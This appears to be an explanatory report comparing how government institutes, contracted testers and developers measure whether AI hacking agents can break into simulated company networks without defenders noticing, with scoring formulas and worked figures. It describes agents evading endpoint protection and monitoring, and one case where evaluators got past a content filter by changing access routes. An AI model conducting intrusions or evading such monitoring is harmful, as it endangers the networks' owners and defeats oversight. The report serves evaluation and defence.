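# Comparing stealth test results for AI hacking agents across government institutes, contracted testers and developers

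## What is a stealth test of an AI hacking agent, and who runs one?

A stealth test measures whether an AI agent can break into a computer network and reach its goal there without the network's defenders noticing. An agent here is a language model that issues commands to a computer, reads the output and chooses its next command, often for hours and without human help. Software called a harness gives the model its tools and memory, and limits how long it may work and how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it may use. The same model can be a much better or worse attacker in a different harness, so a test result applies to the combination of model and harness.

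Evaluators usually run these tests in a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for testing attack and defence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its agents a challenge there, such as finding a protected piece of data, and leaves them to work on it alone over many steps. Each complete attempt is called a run. Earlier tests mostly used "capture-the-flag" puzzles, which check one skill at a time. To get past that limit, AISI built *The Last Ones*, a range that involves a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

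A range can measure whether an agent breaks in without measuring whether it does so unnoticed. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* therefore left open whether the model could attack a well-defended system. AISI's hardest range to date, Zero Energy, runs automated protection on its computers, but Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that it has no security team and no responder, human or AI. An agent's success at Zero Energy therefore doesn't show whether a security team would have caught it.

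Stealth here means the degree to which an intruding agent reaches its goal without the network's defenders noticing, and a stealth score is any number an evaluator reports for it. Security professionals also use a broader term, "operational security". *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, defines it as remaining hidden during and after an operation, which includes the traces an intruder leaves for investigators.

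Whether a model conceals its behaviour from its own developers is a separate question, involving different observers and evidence. OpenAI, for example, addresses it by monitoring the complete record of what GPT-6 Astra does, including its written reasoning, which the defenders of an attacked network would never see.

### From a login to a score

In a hypothetical run, an agent already controls the reception-desk computer of a simulated company and is trying to get a file from a research server. Twelve minutes in, it logs in to that server with an employee's account.

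Several sensors may record the login, and their records are called telemetry. The server's operating system logs the account, the time and the machine the login came from. A network device logs the connection. Endpoint protection, which is software on each computer that monitors for hostile activity and may block it, records the programs that start after the login.

Each record is of limited use on the computer that made it, so organisations commonly forward telemetry to one place, where software and people can search it all at once. This is central log monitoring, and the product that does it is usually a "SIEM" (security information and event management system). *Synthetic APTs* (2026), an experiment that set AI attackers against an AI defender, typically placed the defender on a SIEM server and gave it the central logs, endpoint detection and network monitoring. If nobody had switched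 on login records for the research server, or if the records got lost on the way, the agent's login would leave nothing to find in the central logs, however clumsy it was.

A detection rule is a condition that raises an alert when telemetry meets it. In the invented company, one rule covers any login to a research server from a machine outside the research department, so the agent's login raises an alert. If the security team had set a threshold of, say, three such logins within an hour, the same login with the same telemetry would have raised no alert. Rules of this kind are short pieces of text that people can read, exchange and test. *CTI-REALM* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents write detection rules, both as Sigma rules (a common format that is not tied to one product) and as queries that run directly on stored logs. It bases the evaluation on telemetry from attacks that its makers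 carried out on real infrastructure. The rules in force during a test make up its rule set.

Test results are harder to interpret when the target runs commercial endpoint protection. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) write that the leading products once relied on rules set by the customer, but now use AI components that work beside those rules and increasingly replace them. They call the result a black box. An evaluator who installs such a product can see that it raised no alert, but may have no way to find out why.

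An alert is only a suspicion. An analyst, either a person or an AI system, has to look at the surrounding telemetry and either dismiss the alert or escalate it as a probable attack. ALERT-BENCH, the benchmark in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), tests only this decision, using a mix of alerts from attacks and alerts from harmless activity. Evaluators also have to count false alarms, which are alerts on harmless activity, because a rule that raised an alert at every login would catch the agent every time but be useless, since the analyst would have thousands of employees' logins to work through. In the invented run, the analyst sees that the employee sometimes covers for a colleague in research and dismisses the alert at minute 20.

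Some tests also include an active defender, a person or AI system that investigates alerts and responds during the attack. The defender in *Synthetic APTs* started work 30 minutes before the attacker and could block network addresses, lock accounts and isolate services. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested how much difference such a defender makes by running each scenario first without one and then with one, on the same infrastructure. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that tests now need active defenders to be informative at all. They add that such tests cost more to build and that their results depend on how skilled the defenders are.

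The detection stack is everything between the login and the analyst's verdict, including the sensors, the thresholds and the analyst. At minute 50 the agent reads the file it was after, and evaluators can score this same run differently without any of them making a mistake. An evaluator who counts any alert as a detection will record that the agent was detected, and one who counts only confirmed intrusions will record that it was not. *Synthetic APTs* would instead record the time from the attacker's first observable action to the first detection event.

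### Who runs the tests, and what each can see

A full account of a stealth test requires knowledge of the model, the network and the detection stack, and this knowledge is often split among different organisations.

AISI sees a good deal of all three. Developers give it versions of their models with the safeguards against hacking requests disabled, so it can measure what a model can do rather than what it agrees to do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the OpenAI models it tested had these safeguards disabled. AISI also commissions its own ranges and can consult the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, which helped review the security design of Zero Energy. In another experiment, AISI ran several models on a staging copy of its own computer systems, with the same detection tools as the live version.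 This was unusual and valuable because AISI owned the detection tools and relies on the same ones every day.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. It was first called the AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name that most documents use. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Its access to models depends largely on developers' cooperation. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that participation is voluntary. Access can also differ between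 agencies. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from the public, the Commerce Department's institute and the National Security Agency could use it, but CISA, which defends civilian federal networks, could not.

Both institutes belong to an international network of government bodies that test AI. The network began work in 2024 and organises joint exercises, but its members do the testing, each with its own staff and equipment.

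Contracted testers such as Irregular work directly with developers. Irregular can connect its test platform to either the bare model or the full agent, including the harness (the software around the model), which affects the result. Some of its challenges test "evasion", in which the agent has to complete a task without being detected by monitoring systems such as endpoint protection. The agent gets a limited number of interactions and succeeds if its commands or output contain a "flag", an unguessable string of characters hidden in the environment. The flag makes it clear whether a run succeeded. Irregular writes most of its challenges itself and keeps them out of public collections so that models cannot have memorised the answers during training, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check what a given challenge demands.

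Range builders know the network best. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI build Zero Energy, and SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* offers ranges to governments and AI companies. For its standard scenarios, the builder knows at least one route by which an attacker can succeed, and clients can compare a model's performance with that of human experts. Zero Energy is an exception, since nobody deliberately planted a route in it. Sharing a supplier could make clients' results easier to compare, but SpecterOps sells dozens of ready-made scenarios and builds custom ones on request, so two clients may not have run the same test.

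Developers' own teams have the most access to the model. They can test it before anyone else, read its reasoning and change the harness at will, but they also have the most at stake in the results. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind team (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) criticised existing cyber evaluations as ad hoc and proposed examining an attack from end to end, so that defenders could tell where to focus first.

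Academic and independent researchers also run experiments, some of which need no detection stack. In *StealthBench* (2026), language models judge an agent's stealth from the transcript of what it did. *StealthBench* leaves for later work whether real endpoint protection would catch the lapses the judges mark down. Until that is known, a StealthBench rating is best read as an opinion about how careful the agent was.

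### Who uses the results

The most consequential use of these tests is in deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's safety policy has a "Critical" level for hacking ability, which a model reaches if, among other things, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming model, Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the company was delaying the release. People and software commonly watch hardened targets, so it is hard to judge whether a model meets this criterion without knowing whether it would get caught, even though the criterion has no separate condition for stealth.

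Test results also shape the safeguards on released models. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse more requests for prohibited hacking help. Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts to trick it in OpenAI's own test set, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also places stricter limits on accounts it considers risky.

Defenders are the third audience. After the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported NCSC's call for organisations to reassess their resilience at once. AISI's advice in April had been more specific and included comprehensive logging, which most of the detection stack depends on. A security manager choosing between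 better logging and more analysts would like to know which of the two catches AI agents. A stealth test can help with that choice only if its report states which parts of the stack were present.

All of these users can make serious mistakes if they compare scores from different tests directly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 52% on evasion challenges. Suppose that another developer has promised to match Astra's safeguards for any model that is at least as stealthy. Its new model reaches its goal unnoticed in 30% of runs in a range with an active defender, so the developer concludes that the model is less stealthy than Astra and releases it with lighter safeguards. But Astra's 52% came from a different set of tasks, and Astra never faced that defender. If it had, it might have succeeded in only 10% of runs, which would make the new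 model three times as likely to get through unnoticed.

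## What have institutes, contracted testers and developers reported?

AISI has published detailed results on whether AI agents can take over a simulated company network, but it didn't ask those agents to stay hidden. Irregular publishes percentages for challenges in which an agent must avoid detection, but keeps the challenges private. OpenAI's headline findings cover whether its models can complete an attack at all. The same few models appear in all of these reports, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because they don't all measure stealth.

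### AISI's undefended ranges

In April 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at *The Last Ones*, the 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did three times. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other range, *Cooling Tower*, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI warned against reading much into that failure because the model got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers, not its industrial equipment.

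These figures don't measure stealth, because the tests had no defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. They also can't be converted into a stealth score. On a defended network, an agent that would otherwise have reached step 22 might lose its access at step 5, and the average number of steps doesn't show how often that would happen.

In its April report, AISI predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the most capable models. It promised future ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

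A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on the same two ranges. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed *The Last Ones* in 6 of 10 attempts and *Cooling Tower* in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on *The Last Ones* could be chance, since two equally good agents with ten attempts each would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The *Cooling Tower* result makes a real improvement more likely, because no model had completed that range before. Both versions are called "Claude Mythos Preview", so any quoted score needs the version or test date.

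### Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest of them, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separately administered corporate, management and research sections. Staff log in through single sign-on, and administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated machine. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the network has endpoint protection.

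The agent starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no account there. Its objective is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section, which it proves by recovering the scrambled form (the "hash") of the main administrator's password. Zorz reports that the agents received only this objective. An agent would therefore meet it regardless of how many alerts it set off.

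GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of a high success rate, though an agent with a true rate of 78% would also succeed 12 times in a row about one time in twenty. Comparisons with another laboratory's results also depend on how each counts interrupted runs, because counting them as failures gives a lower success rate than leaving them out.

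The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Runs of the same model also varied a lot. One GPT-6.2 Astra run took only 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

A slow attack on a range without a security team costs more money but is otherwise no worse than a fast one, but if a team is on duty, the extra time could matter a great deal. GPT-6 Astra's median run would have given analysts nearly two days to notice something, while GPT-6.2 Astra's would have given them well under one day. If both models set off the same number of alerts in a run, the slower one would still probably get caught more often, because the analysts would have more time to work through the alerts before it reached its goal. Two models that solve Zero Energy every time could therefore get quite different scores on a range with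 an active defender.

#### What the endpoint protection shows

Of the three defences that AISI promised in April, Zero Energy has only the endpoint protection. (AISI has built other ranges since April, and some of those may have more.)

Endpoint protection can block hostile activity, so the results show that automated blocking wasn't enough to stop either Astra model. The protection may still have detected the agents. These products can raise an alert about an action and still allow it, on the assumption that an analyst will look at the alert, but Zero Energy had no analyst.

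AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a test of whether models can find and exploit an attack path by themselves. The figures for solved runs, hours, tokens and cost fit that aim, but they don't show whether the endpoint protection raised alerts during the 23 successful runs, or whether AISI recorded them. Knowing what alerts the protection raised would help a great deal.

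If such a record exists, AISI could get a rough stealth score from runs it has already done. It could show experienced analysts the stored alerts in the order they arrived and ask when they would have declared an attack. The score would have limits, because analysts who know they are looking at a test are likely to be more suspicious than analysts on an ordinary shift. They also couldn't lock an account and see how the agent reacted. But unlike the count of solved runs, the score would measure detection.

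#### AISI's caveats

AISI lists several ways Zero Energy differs from a real, well-run network. Most concern how hard the range was to break into, but some would also affect a stealth score.

The most awkward problem is a fault in the range's router that let the agents reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine. AISI had meant them to take over the company's outward-facing computers first, so the fault made part of the intended attack optional. This would distort even a complete record of alerts, because agents can skip computers whose sensors might otherwise have detected them.

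AISI had also switched off virtualization-based security, a group of Windows protections that worked badly on the range because its computers are virtual machines. The group includes Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets separate from the rest of the system. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, the systems had only patches from before September 2026, so they were at least two months behind a network whose administrators install every update promptly.

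It's hard to say how much any of this helped the agents. The Astra models might or might not still solve the range every time if a laboratory rebuilt it with a repaired router, current patches and the Windows protections switched on. The rebuilt range would be a different test, even if it kept the same name.

The simulated company is small, keeps everything on its own premises and has no real users. Most organisations now rely on cloud services for at least some of their logins and security tools, and those services produce their own telemetry. Unless an evaluator simulates employees who forget passwords, install odd software or work at midnight, a detection rule can perform very well on a range but raise too many false alarms to be usable in a real office.

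AISI also notes that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the agent's performance, so the result may understate the danger.

Zero Energy doesn't yet allow a comparison between developers, because all three models in the published results are OpenAI's. AISI expects to test other developers' models later.

### Irregular's Evasion challenges

Irregular comes closer to measuring stealth. Its "Atomic Challenges" are 22 short, single-objective tasks in three domains. Network Attack Simulation covers work such as mapping a network and dealing with its firewalls. Vulnerability Research and Exploitation covers finding and exploiting software flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says the third domain, Evasion, includes avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools. This is a different kind of measurement from StealthBench,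 in which language models judge a transcript.

Irregular has published average success rates from two rounds of testing, with GPT-5.6 Sol in both:

| Domain | GPT-5.5, earlier round | GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier round | GPT-5.6 Sol, later round | GPT-6 Astra, later round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Network Attack Simulation | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability Research and Exploitation | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |

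GPT-6 Astra did no better at evasion than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it never failed in the other two domains. But in the same assessment, its average on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attack scenarios, was 59%, up from Sol's 27%.

The flat score may mean that stealth lags behind other hacking skills. Irregular's written judgements fit this explanation. Its *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* names operational security among the weaknesses that limit the model in real attacks, and Irregular listed the same weakness for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the challenges could also have caused the flat score, and Irregular's figures give some reason to suspect this.

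GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. It succeeded every time in the other two domains, so the two challenges it never solved must both be in Evasion. Its 52% there is therefore an average of two zeros and much higher scores on other challenges. Irregular doesn't give the number of challenges in each domain, but if Evasion had seven that counted equally, the average success rate on the other five would be about 73%. The agent handles some monitored tasks well and fails completely at others, rather than being detected about half the time on each, so it would matter a great deal to a defender which tools were guarding the two unsolved challenges.

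In the earlier round, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 challenges at least once. If the challenges stayed the same, an older and generally weaker model solved two Evasion challenges that GPT-6 Astra never solved. The difference could be due to chance on hard challenges, where one success in many attempts counts as a solve. Irregular may also have changed the challenges.

"Solved at least once" is a generous standard for stealth. GPT-5.5 also solved every challenge at least once, but its average in Evasion was only 54%. An agent that fails to crack a piece of software can usually try again, but an intruder who gets caught may not be able to, because the defenders now know about the attack and can lock the account or disconnect the computer. The average is therefore a better measure of stealth, and the success rate on the first attempt would be better still.

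GPT-6 Astra's average failure rate of 48% on Evasion challenges includes more than detections. An agent can fail because a monitoring tool caught it, because it ran out of interactions or because it couldn't do the underlying task. To give a detection rate, an evaluator would have to report these causes separately.

### One model with two Evasion scores

GPT-5.6 Sol's Evasion score fell from 56% in the earlier round to 51% in the later one. Irregular gives no reason for the drop, but its other results narrow down the possible causes.

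The model's scores fell in all three domains, by 5 points in Evasion, 4 in Network Attack Simulation and 6 in Vulnerability Research and Exploitation. If Irregular had only updated the monitoring tools in its Evasion challenges, the other two scores should not have changed. The similar drops suggest a change that affected all three domains, such as a different harness, interaction limit or model version. This evidence is weak, though, because random variation alone would lower all three scores one time in eight.

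Irregular may have tested slightly different versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in its two rounds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on that family of models, says that OpenAI's comparison figures for older models come from recent snapshots of those models and may differ slightly from the figures it first published.

A general decline in the model's abilities is less likely. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's benchmark of attacks on real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol first solved 19 of 197 challenges (about 10%) and later 34 of 226 (about 15%). The pool of challenges had changed, so these results aren't directly comparable either. CyScenarioBench also changed, from 11 scenarios to 10, and the model's average there barely changed, from 28% to 27%. The Atomic set had 22 challenges both times, but Irregular could have replaced some of them.

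Chance alone may explain the drop, depending on the number of runs. With seven Evasion challenges and ten runs of each, random variation would typically move the difference between two rounds by up to 8 percentage points, so a 5-point drop would not be evidence of a real change. With a hundred runs per challenge, the typical variation would be less than 3 points, and the same drop would start to look like a real change. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a score is published without the number of runs.

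Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in the later round and found them level at avoiding detection. A reader who instead compares Sol's score from the earlier round (56%) with Astra's from the later one (52%) will conclude that the newer model is worse. Sol's two scores differ by more than the two models' scores do in either round, even though the tester, the name of the test and the number of challenges stayed the same. Scores from two laboratories that share none of these could easily differ by much more, even if the models were equally good at avoiding detection.

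### OpenAI's findings and the word "hardened"

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, dated July 2026, opens with six main findings. One is that GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Terra could find vulnerabilities and produce parts of exploits, but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target without human help. OpenAI therefore treated both models as "High" in hacking ability, one level below "Critical".

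None of the six findings covers whether defenders of an attacked network would notice the model. Several cover monitoring, but only OpenAI's monitoring of its users and of what its models write.

In the card, OpenAI shows how results change with reasoning effort (how much thinking a model does on a problem) instead of giving a single score. Reports on stealth could usefully do the same. An agent that thinks for longer before each command might well be more careful, or it might just take longer and give defenders more time. Irregular reports only a single percentage for Evasion, which isn't enough to tell these effects apart.

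The evaluators agree that GPT-5.6 Sol has limitations. OpenAI found that it couldn't complete attacks on hardened targets, Irregular saw clear limitations in its performance against such targets, and the model failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

Irregular and AISI seem to disagree about GPT-6 Astra. Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while AISI saw the same model take over a hardened network in every run that finished. They can both be right, because the targets differed. FrontierCyber sets a fixed objective for each individual product, such as a phone or a database system, and Irregular's hardest category there remained unsolved. Zero Energy is a whole network with many places to look for a weakness, and some of its protections were off. The budgets and harnesses may also have differed. No agreed definition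 of "hardened" settles which result counts for more.

This matters because OpenAI's "Critical" level refers to hardened targets. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at its launch in November 2026. According to Constantin, AISI said its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. The results are strong evidence that the models can break into a well-built network, but they don't show how far the models would get before a security team noticed.

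Of the results below, only Irregular's percentages depend on whether a defence detected the agent.

| Evaluator and test | Defences present | What counted as detection | Number reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, *The Last Ones*, April 2026 | No active defenders or defensive tools | Nothing; alarms carried no penalty | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 runs solved |
| AISI, Zero Energy, December 2026 | Automated endpoint protection; no security team or responder | Not part of the agents' objective | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs solved; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 finished runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |
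| Irregular, Evasion, earlier round | Existing security and monitoring tools | Detection by those tools; exact conditions private | Average success: GPT-5.6 Sol 56%, GPT-5.5 54% |
| Irregular, Evasion, later round | Existing security and monitoring tools | Detection by those tools; exact conditions private | Average success: GPT-6 Astra 52%, GPT-5.6 Sol 51% |
| OpenAI, headline findings on GPT-5.6, July 2026 | "Hardened targets", without further detail | Not mentioned | No complete autonomous attack; no rate given |

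## Why do stealth scores for the same agent differ between tests?

A stealth score depends on the agent, the scoring formula, who or what had to notice the intrusion, the detection rules in force and the network under attack. The same agent can get a different score if an evaluator changes any of the last four. Scores also vary by chance, but the differences described here would remain without it.

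### Four measures

Suppose an evaluator completes N runs. The agent reaches its goal in S of them, and in U of those S runs the defenders notice nothing. Two percentages follow from these counts:

- Undetected success rate = U / N
- Stealth among successes = U / S

The undetected success rate is the share of all attempts in which the agent achieves its goal without being detected. Stealth among successes is the share of successful attempts that go undetected. The undetected success rate equals stealth among successes multiplied by the overall success rate, S / N, so an agent that gets better at breaking in can double its undetected success rate without becoming any stealthier.

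In a hypothetical test, an agent makes 20 attempts and succeeds in 12. The evaluator keeps all the telemetry and later runs two sets of detection rules over it. Set A flags 6 of the 12 successful runs, and set B flags 9.

| | Rule set A | Rule set B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs without an alert | 6 | 3 |
| Stealth among successes | 6 / 12 = 50% | 3 / 12 = 25% |
| Undetected success rate | 6 / 20 = 30% | 3 / 20 = 15% |

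All four percentages are correct and come from the same logs. If one laboratory published the 50% and another the 15%, readers would probably conclude that the laboratories had tested very different agents.

Neither measure depends on whether the defenders noticed the agent in the 8 failed runs. This can make stealth among successes badly misleading when defenders can stop the attack. Suppose they notice the agent in all 8 failed runs and throw it out each time, but notice nothing in the other 12. Stealth among successes is then 100%, even though the agent was caught in 40% of its attempts. The undetected success rate is 60%, which is a much better guide to what the agent could do in a similar network. Stealth among successes is mainly useful for studying how carefully an agent works, and only when the agent can carry on after setting off an alert.

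Both percentages also treat a run with one doubtful alert in the same way as a run with 40 obvious ones. A third measure keeps that information:

- Alerts per run = total alerts across all runs / N

The number of alerts depends heavily on the software that produces them. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) compared four log-monitoring set-ups on ten matched simulations of employees misusing their access. The set-ups averaged 36, 66, 107 and 152 confirmed alerts per run. About 68% of the noisiest set-up's confirmed alerts were correct, compared with about 99% of the quietest's. The simulated intruders were insiders, not AI agents, but with an AI agent too, a fourfold difference in alerts per run needn't reflect any difference in what the intruder did.

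Some products also merge alerts. Prinos and Brush, who used an automated attacker to test Microsoft's endpoint protection, point out that for certain blocking rules, one of its main event records lists a given process at most once an hour. A rule that fired 40 times in an hour on the same process would appear there only once.

The last measure is about speed:

- Time to first detection = time of the first detection − time of the agent's first observable action

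Runs in which nobody notices the agent have no detection time, so evaluators have to decide what to do with them. *Synthetic APTs* reports ten experiments on a simulated enterprise network. The defender noticed the attacker in seven of them, after between 8 minutes and about two hours, with a median of 35 minutes. That median leaves out the three stealthiest experiments, in which the defender never noticed anything. If those three count as longer than any measured time, the median falls somewhere between 49 minutes and two hours. It would be less ambiguous to report that half of the attacks were still unnoticed after an hour.

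Recorded detection times can also be wrong. When Prinos and Brush matched the records of two blocking rules against the attacker's own log, the median delays were between 8 and 24 minutes. An error of that size would make a detection time of 8 minutes meaningless. Detection times also depend on which events start and stop the clock. *Synthetic APTs* counts an alert, a log entry or a response by the defender as the first detection, and an evaluator who waited for a confirmed intrusion would report longer times for the same runs.

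### Alerts and analysts

All four measures depend on a person or system noticing the agent. Automatic alerts are the easiest detections to count, and other laboratories can repeat the count if the detection rules are open and the telemetry is stored. But the count isn't very informative unless the evaluator also reports false alarms.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), for example, tested three detection programs on the same 55 attacks, although the AI agents there were the victims and not the intruders. The programs flagged 52, 43 and 55 of the attacks, so the share that went unnoticed was 5%, 22% or 0%, depending on the program. The program that caught every attack also flagged 58 of 60 normal runs, so it barely distinguished attacks from ordinary work. The program that missed the most attacks had the fewest false alarms, at 21 of 60.

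An analyst filters out some false alarms but also dismisses some true alerts. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that investigate security alerts, the AI analyst confirmed 97% of 475 true alerts and dismissed 73% of 319 false ones. *SIR-Bench* cites operational data suggesting that experienced human analysts typically confirm 85 to 90% of true alerts and dismiss 70 to 80% of false ones. The human figures come from a different set of alerts, so they aren't directly comparable with the AI's.

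In the invented test, rule set B flagged 9 of the 12 successful runs. If each flagged run produced a single alert, a human analyst with the success rate in *SIR-Bench* would confirm about 8 and wrongly dismiss the other, which would raise stealth among successes from 25% to 33%. The AI analyst would probably confirm all 9 and leave the score at 25%.

Active defenders vary more than this. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, one AI defender detected an attack through central log monitoring after 32 minutes and contained it after 48. Another built dashboards and blocking rules but never detected the attack through its alerts. In one experiment, the defender monitored a part of the network that the attacker never used. The attacker still took over no computers in more than four and a half hours, mostly because the passwords were strong and the services were already well protected. Stealth among successes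 excludes such a run, while the undetected success rate counts it as a failure, just like a run in which the defender caught the agent within a minute.

### Scores from AI judges

*StealthBench* (July 2026) uses AI judges instead of a detection stack. It tested eight models on 14 scenarios, each built around a small web application with a security flaw and a hidden flag, and scored 771 runs.

Each scenario has a careful route to the flag and a careless one, and the agent's instructions don't mention stealth. Three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3) read the full transcript alongside a written description of what counts as a failure in that scenario. Each judge gives a pass or fail verdict and a score between 0 and 1. The majority verdict stands, and the scores are averaged.

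The judges penalise some behaviour that an ordinary detection rule might never pick up. In one scenario, an agent fails if it changes existing user accounts when it could have proved the same flaw with a new test account. A careful human tester would avoid this, but an attacked company might well have no detection rule for it. No human experts have checked the judges' verdicts.

*StealthBench* reports two scores that closely match the two percentages above. Its "safe success rate" is the share of all valid runs that the agent solved and the judges passed, which corresponds to the undetected success rate. Its "Stealth@Solve" is the judges' average mark across solved runs, which is close to stealth among successes. The two scores rank the models very differently:

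| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Trinity Large Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 117 | 115 |
| Solved | 95 | 47 |
| Solved and passed by the judges | 63 | 40 |
| Safe success rate | 53.8% (first of eight) | 34.8% (joint last) |
| Share of solved runs that passed | 66% | 85% |
| Stealth@Solve | 0.656 | 0.843 (first of eight) |

Trinity, a model from the American company Arcee, is the stealthiest of the eight models when ranked by the share of solved runs that were clean, but joint last when ranked by the share of all runs that were both solved and clean. Opus solved 81% of its runs and 66% of those were clean, while Trinity solved 41% and 85% of those were clean. Opus therefore solved about 53% of all its runs cleanly, compared with about 35% for Trinity, which makes it the greater concern for a defender worried about successful, quiet attacks.

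The results for individual scenarios make it doubtful that Trinity is even the more careful of the two. Trinity got 33 of its 40 clean solves in four scenarios that most models easily solved cleanly. Opus ran those four scenarios 40 times and solved them cleanly every time. Most of Opus's careless solves came from harder scenarios, several of which Trinity rarely or never solved. Outside the four easy scenarios, 23 of Opus's 55 solves were clean (42%), compared with 7 of at most 14 for Trinity. The difference may be real, but 14 solves are too few to tell. Much of Trinity's lead comes from which scenarios it solved, so a fair comparison of carefulness would have to use scenarios that both models can solve.

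#### How far to trust the judges

Each pair of judges gave the same verdict on 90 to 94% of the transcripts, and all three agreed on 88%. This is good evidence that they applied the written criteria consistently, but it doesn't show that a security team would have noticed the runs they marked as failures. All three judges were also among the eight models under test, so they may share blind spots with the agents, although they didn't know which model had produced which transcript.

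The voting rule also affects the score, even when the agents' behaviour is the same. If a run had to pass all three judges instead of two, the overall safe success rate of 43.8% could fall by up to 12 percentage points.

#### The route to the model and the time limit

GPT-5.6 Sol nearly got a very different score because of how the evaluators accessed it. *StealthBench* first tested the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. A content filter intermittently blocked the instructions, and in 50 of 70 runs the agent never issued a command. The evaluators then switched to OpenAI's own interface, using a key that gives approved security researchers wider access. This produced 69 usable runs and a safe success rate of 34.8%.

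If they had kept the first batch and counted the empty runs as failures, the score would have been about 10%, assuming the other 20 runs went as well as the later ones. A reader could easily have concluded that the model was clumsy. The 34.8% score may not be a good guide to how stealthy GPT-5.6 Sol is with reasoning switched on, because the harness only worked with it switched off.

Refusals also make results harder to compare. Claude Opus 5 refused the task every time, and *StealthBench* left it out of the scores. This is reasonable in a test of models under their normal safeguards, but AISI tests versions with those safeguards disabled, so a model could be missing from the *StealthBench* table and near the top of AISI's.

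The harness also stopped any command after 30 seconds, while some of the web applications had a 60-second wait for visitors who sent too many requests. Agents could solve these scenarios cleanly without waiting. But once an agent had hit the request limit, the harness made it awkward to wait, which was the proper response, and may have encouraged the agent to keep sending requests. In one scenario about request limits, agents found the flag in 9 of 42 runs, and the judges passed none of them. It's hard to know how many of those failures were due to the models and how many to the 30-second limit. Running the scenario again with a two-minute command limit would be an easy way to find out.

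### Rule sets, thresholds and products

Where a test does have a detection stack, the choice of rules can affect the stealth score as much as the choice of agent. Security companies often describe their rule sets by how much they cover of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. A rule set covers a technique if at least one rule is labelled with it. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) found that three commercial rule sets covered between 48% and 55% of the techniques in October 2022.

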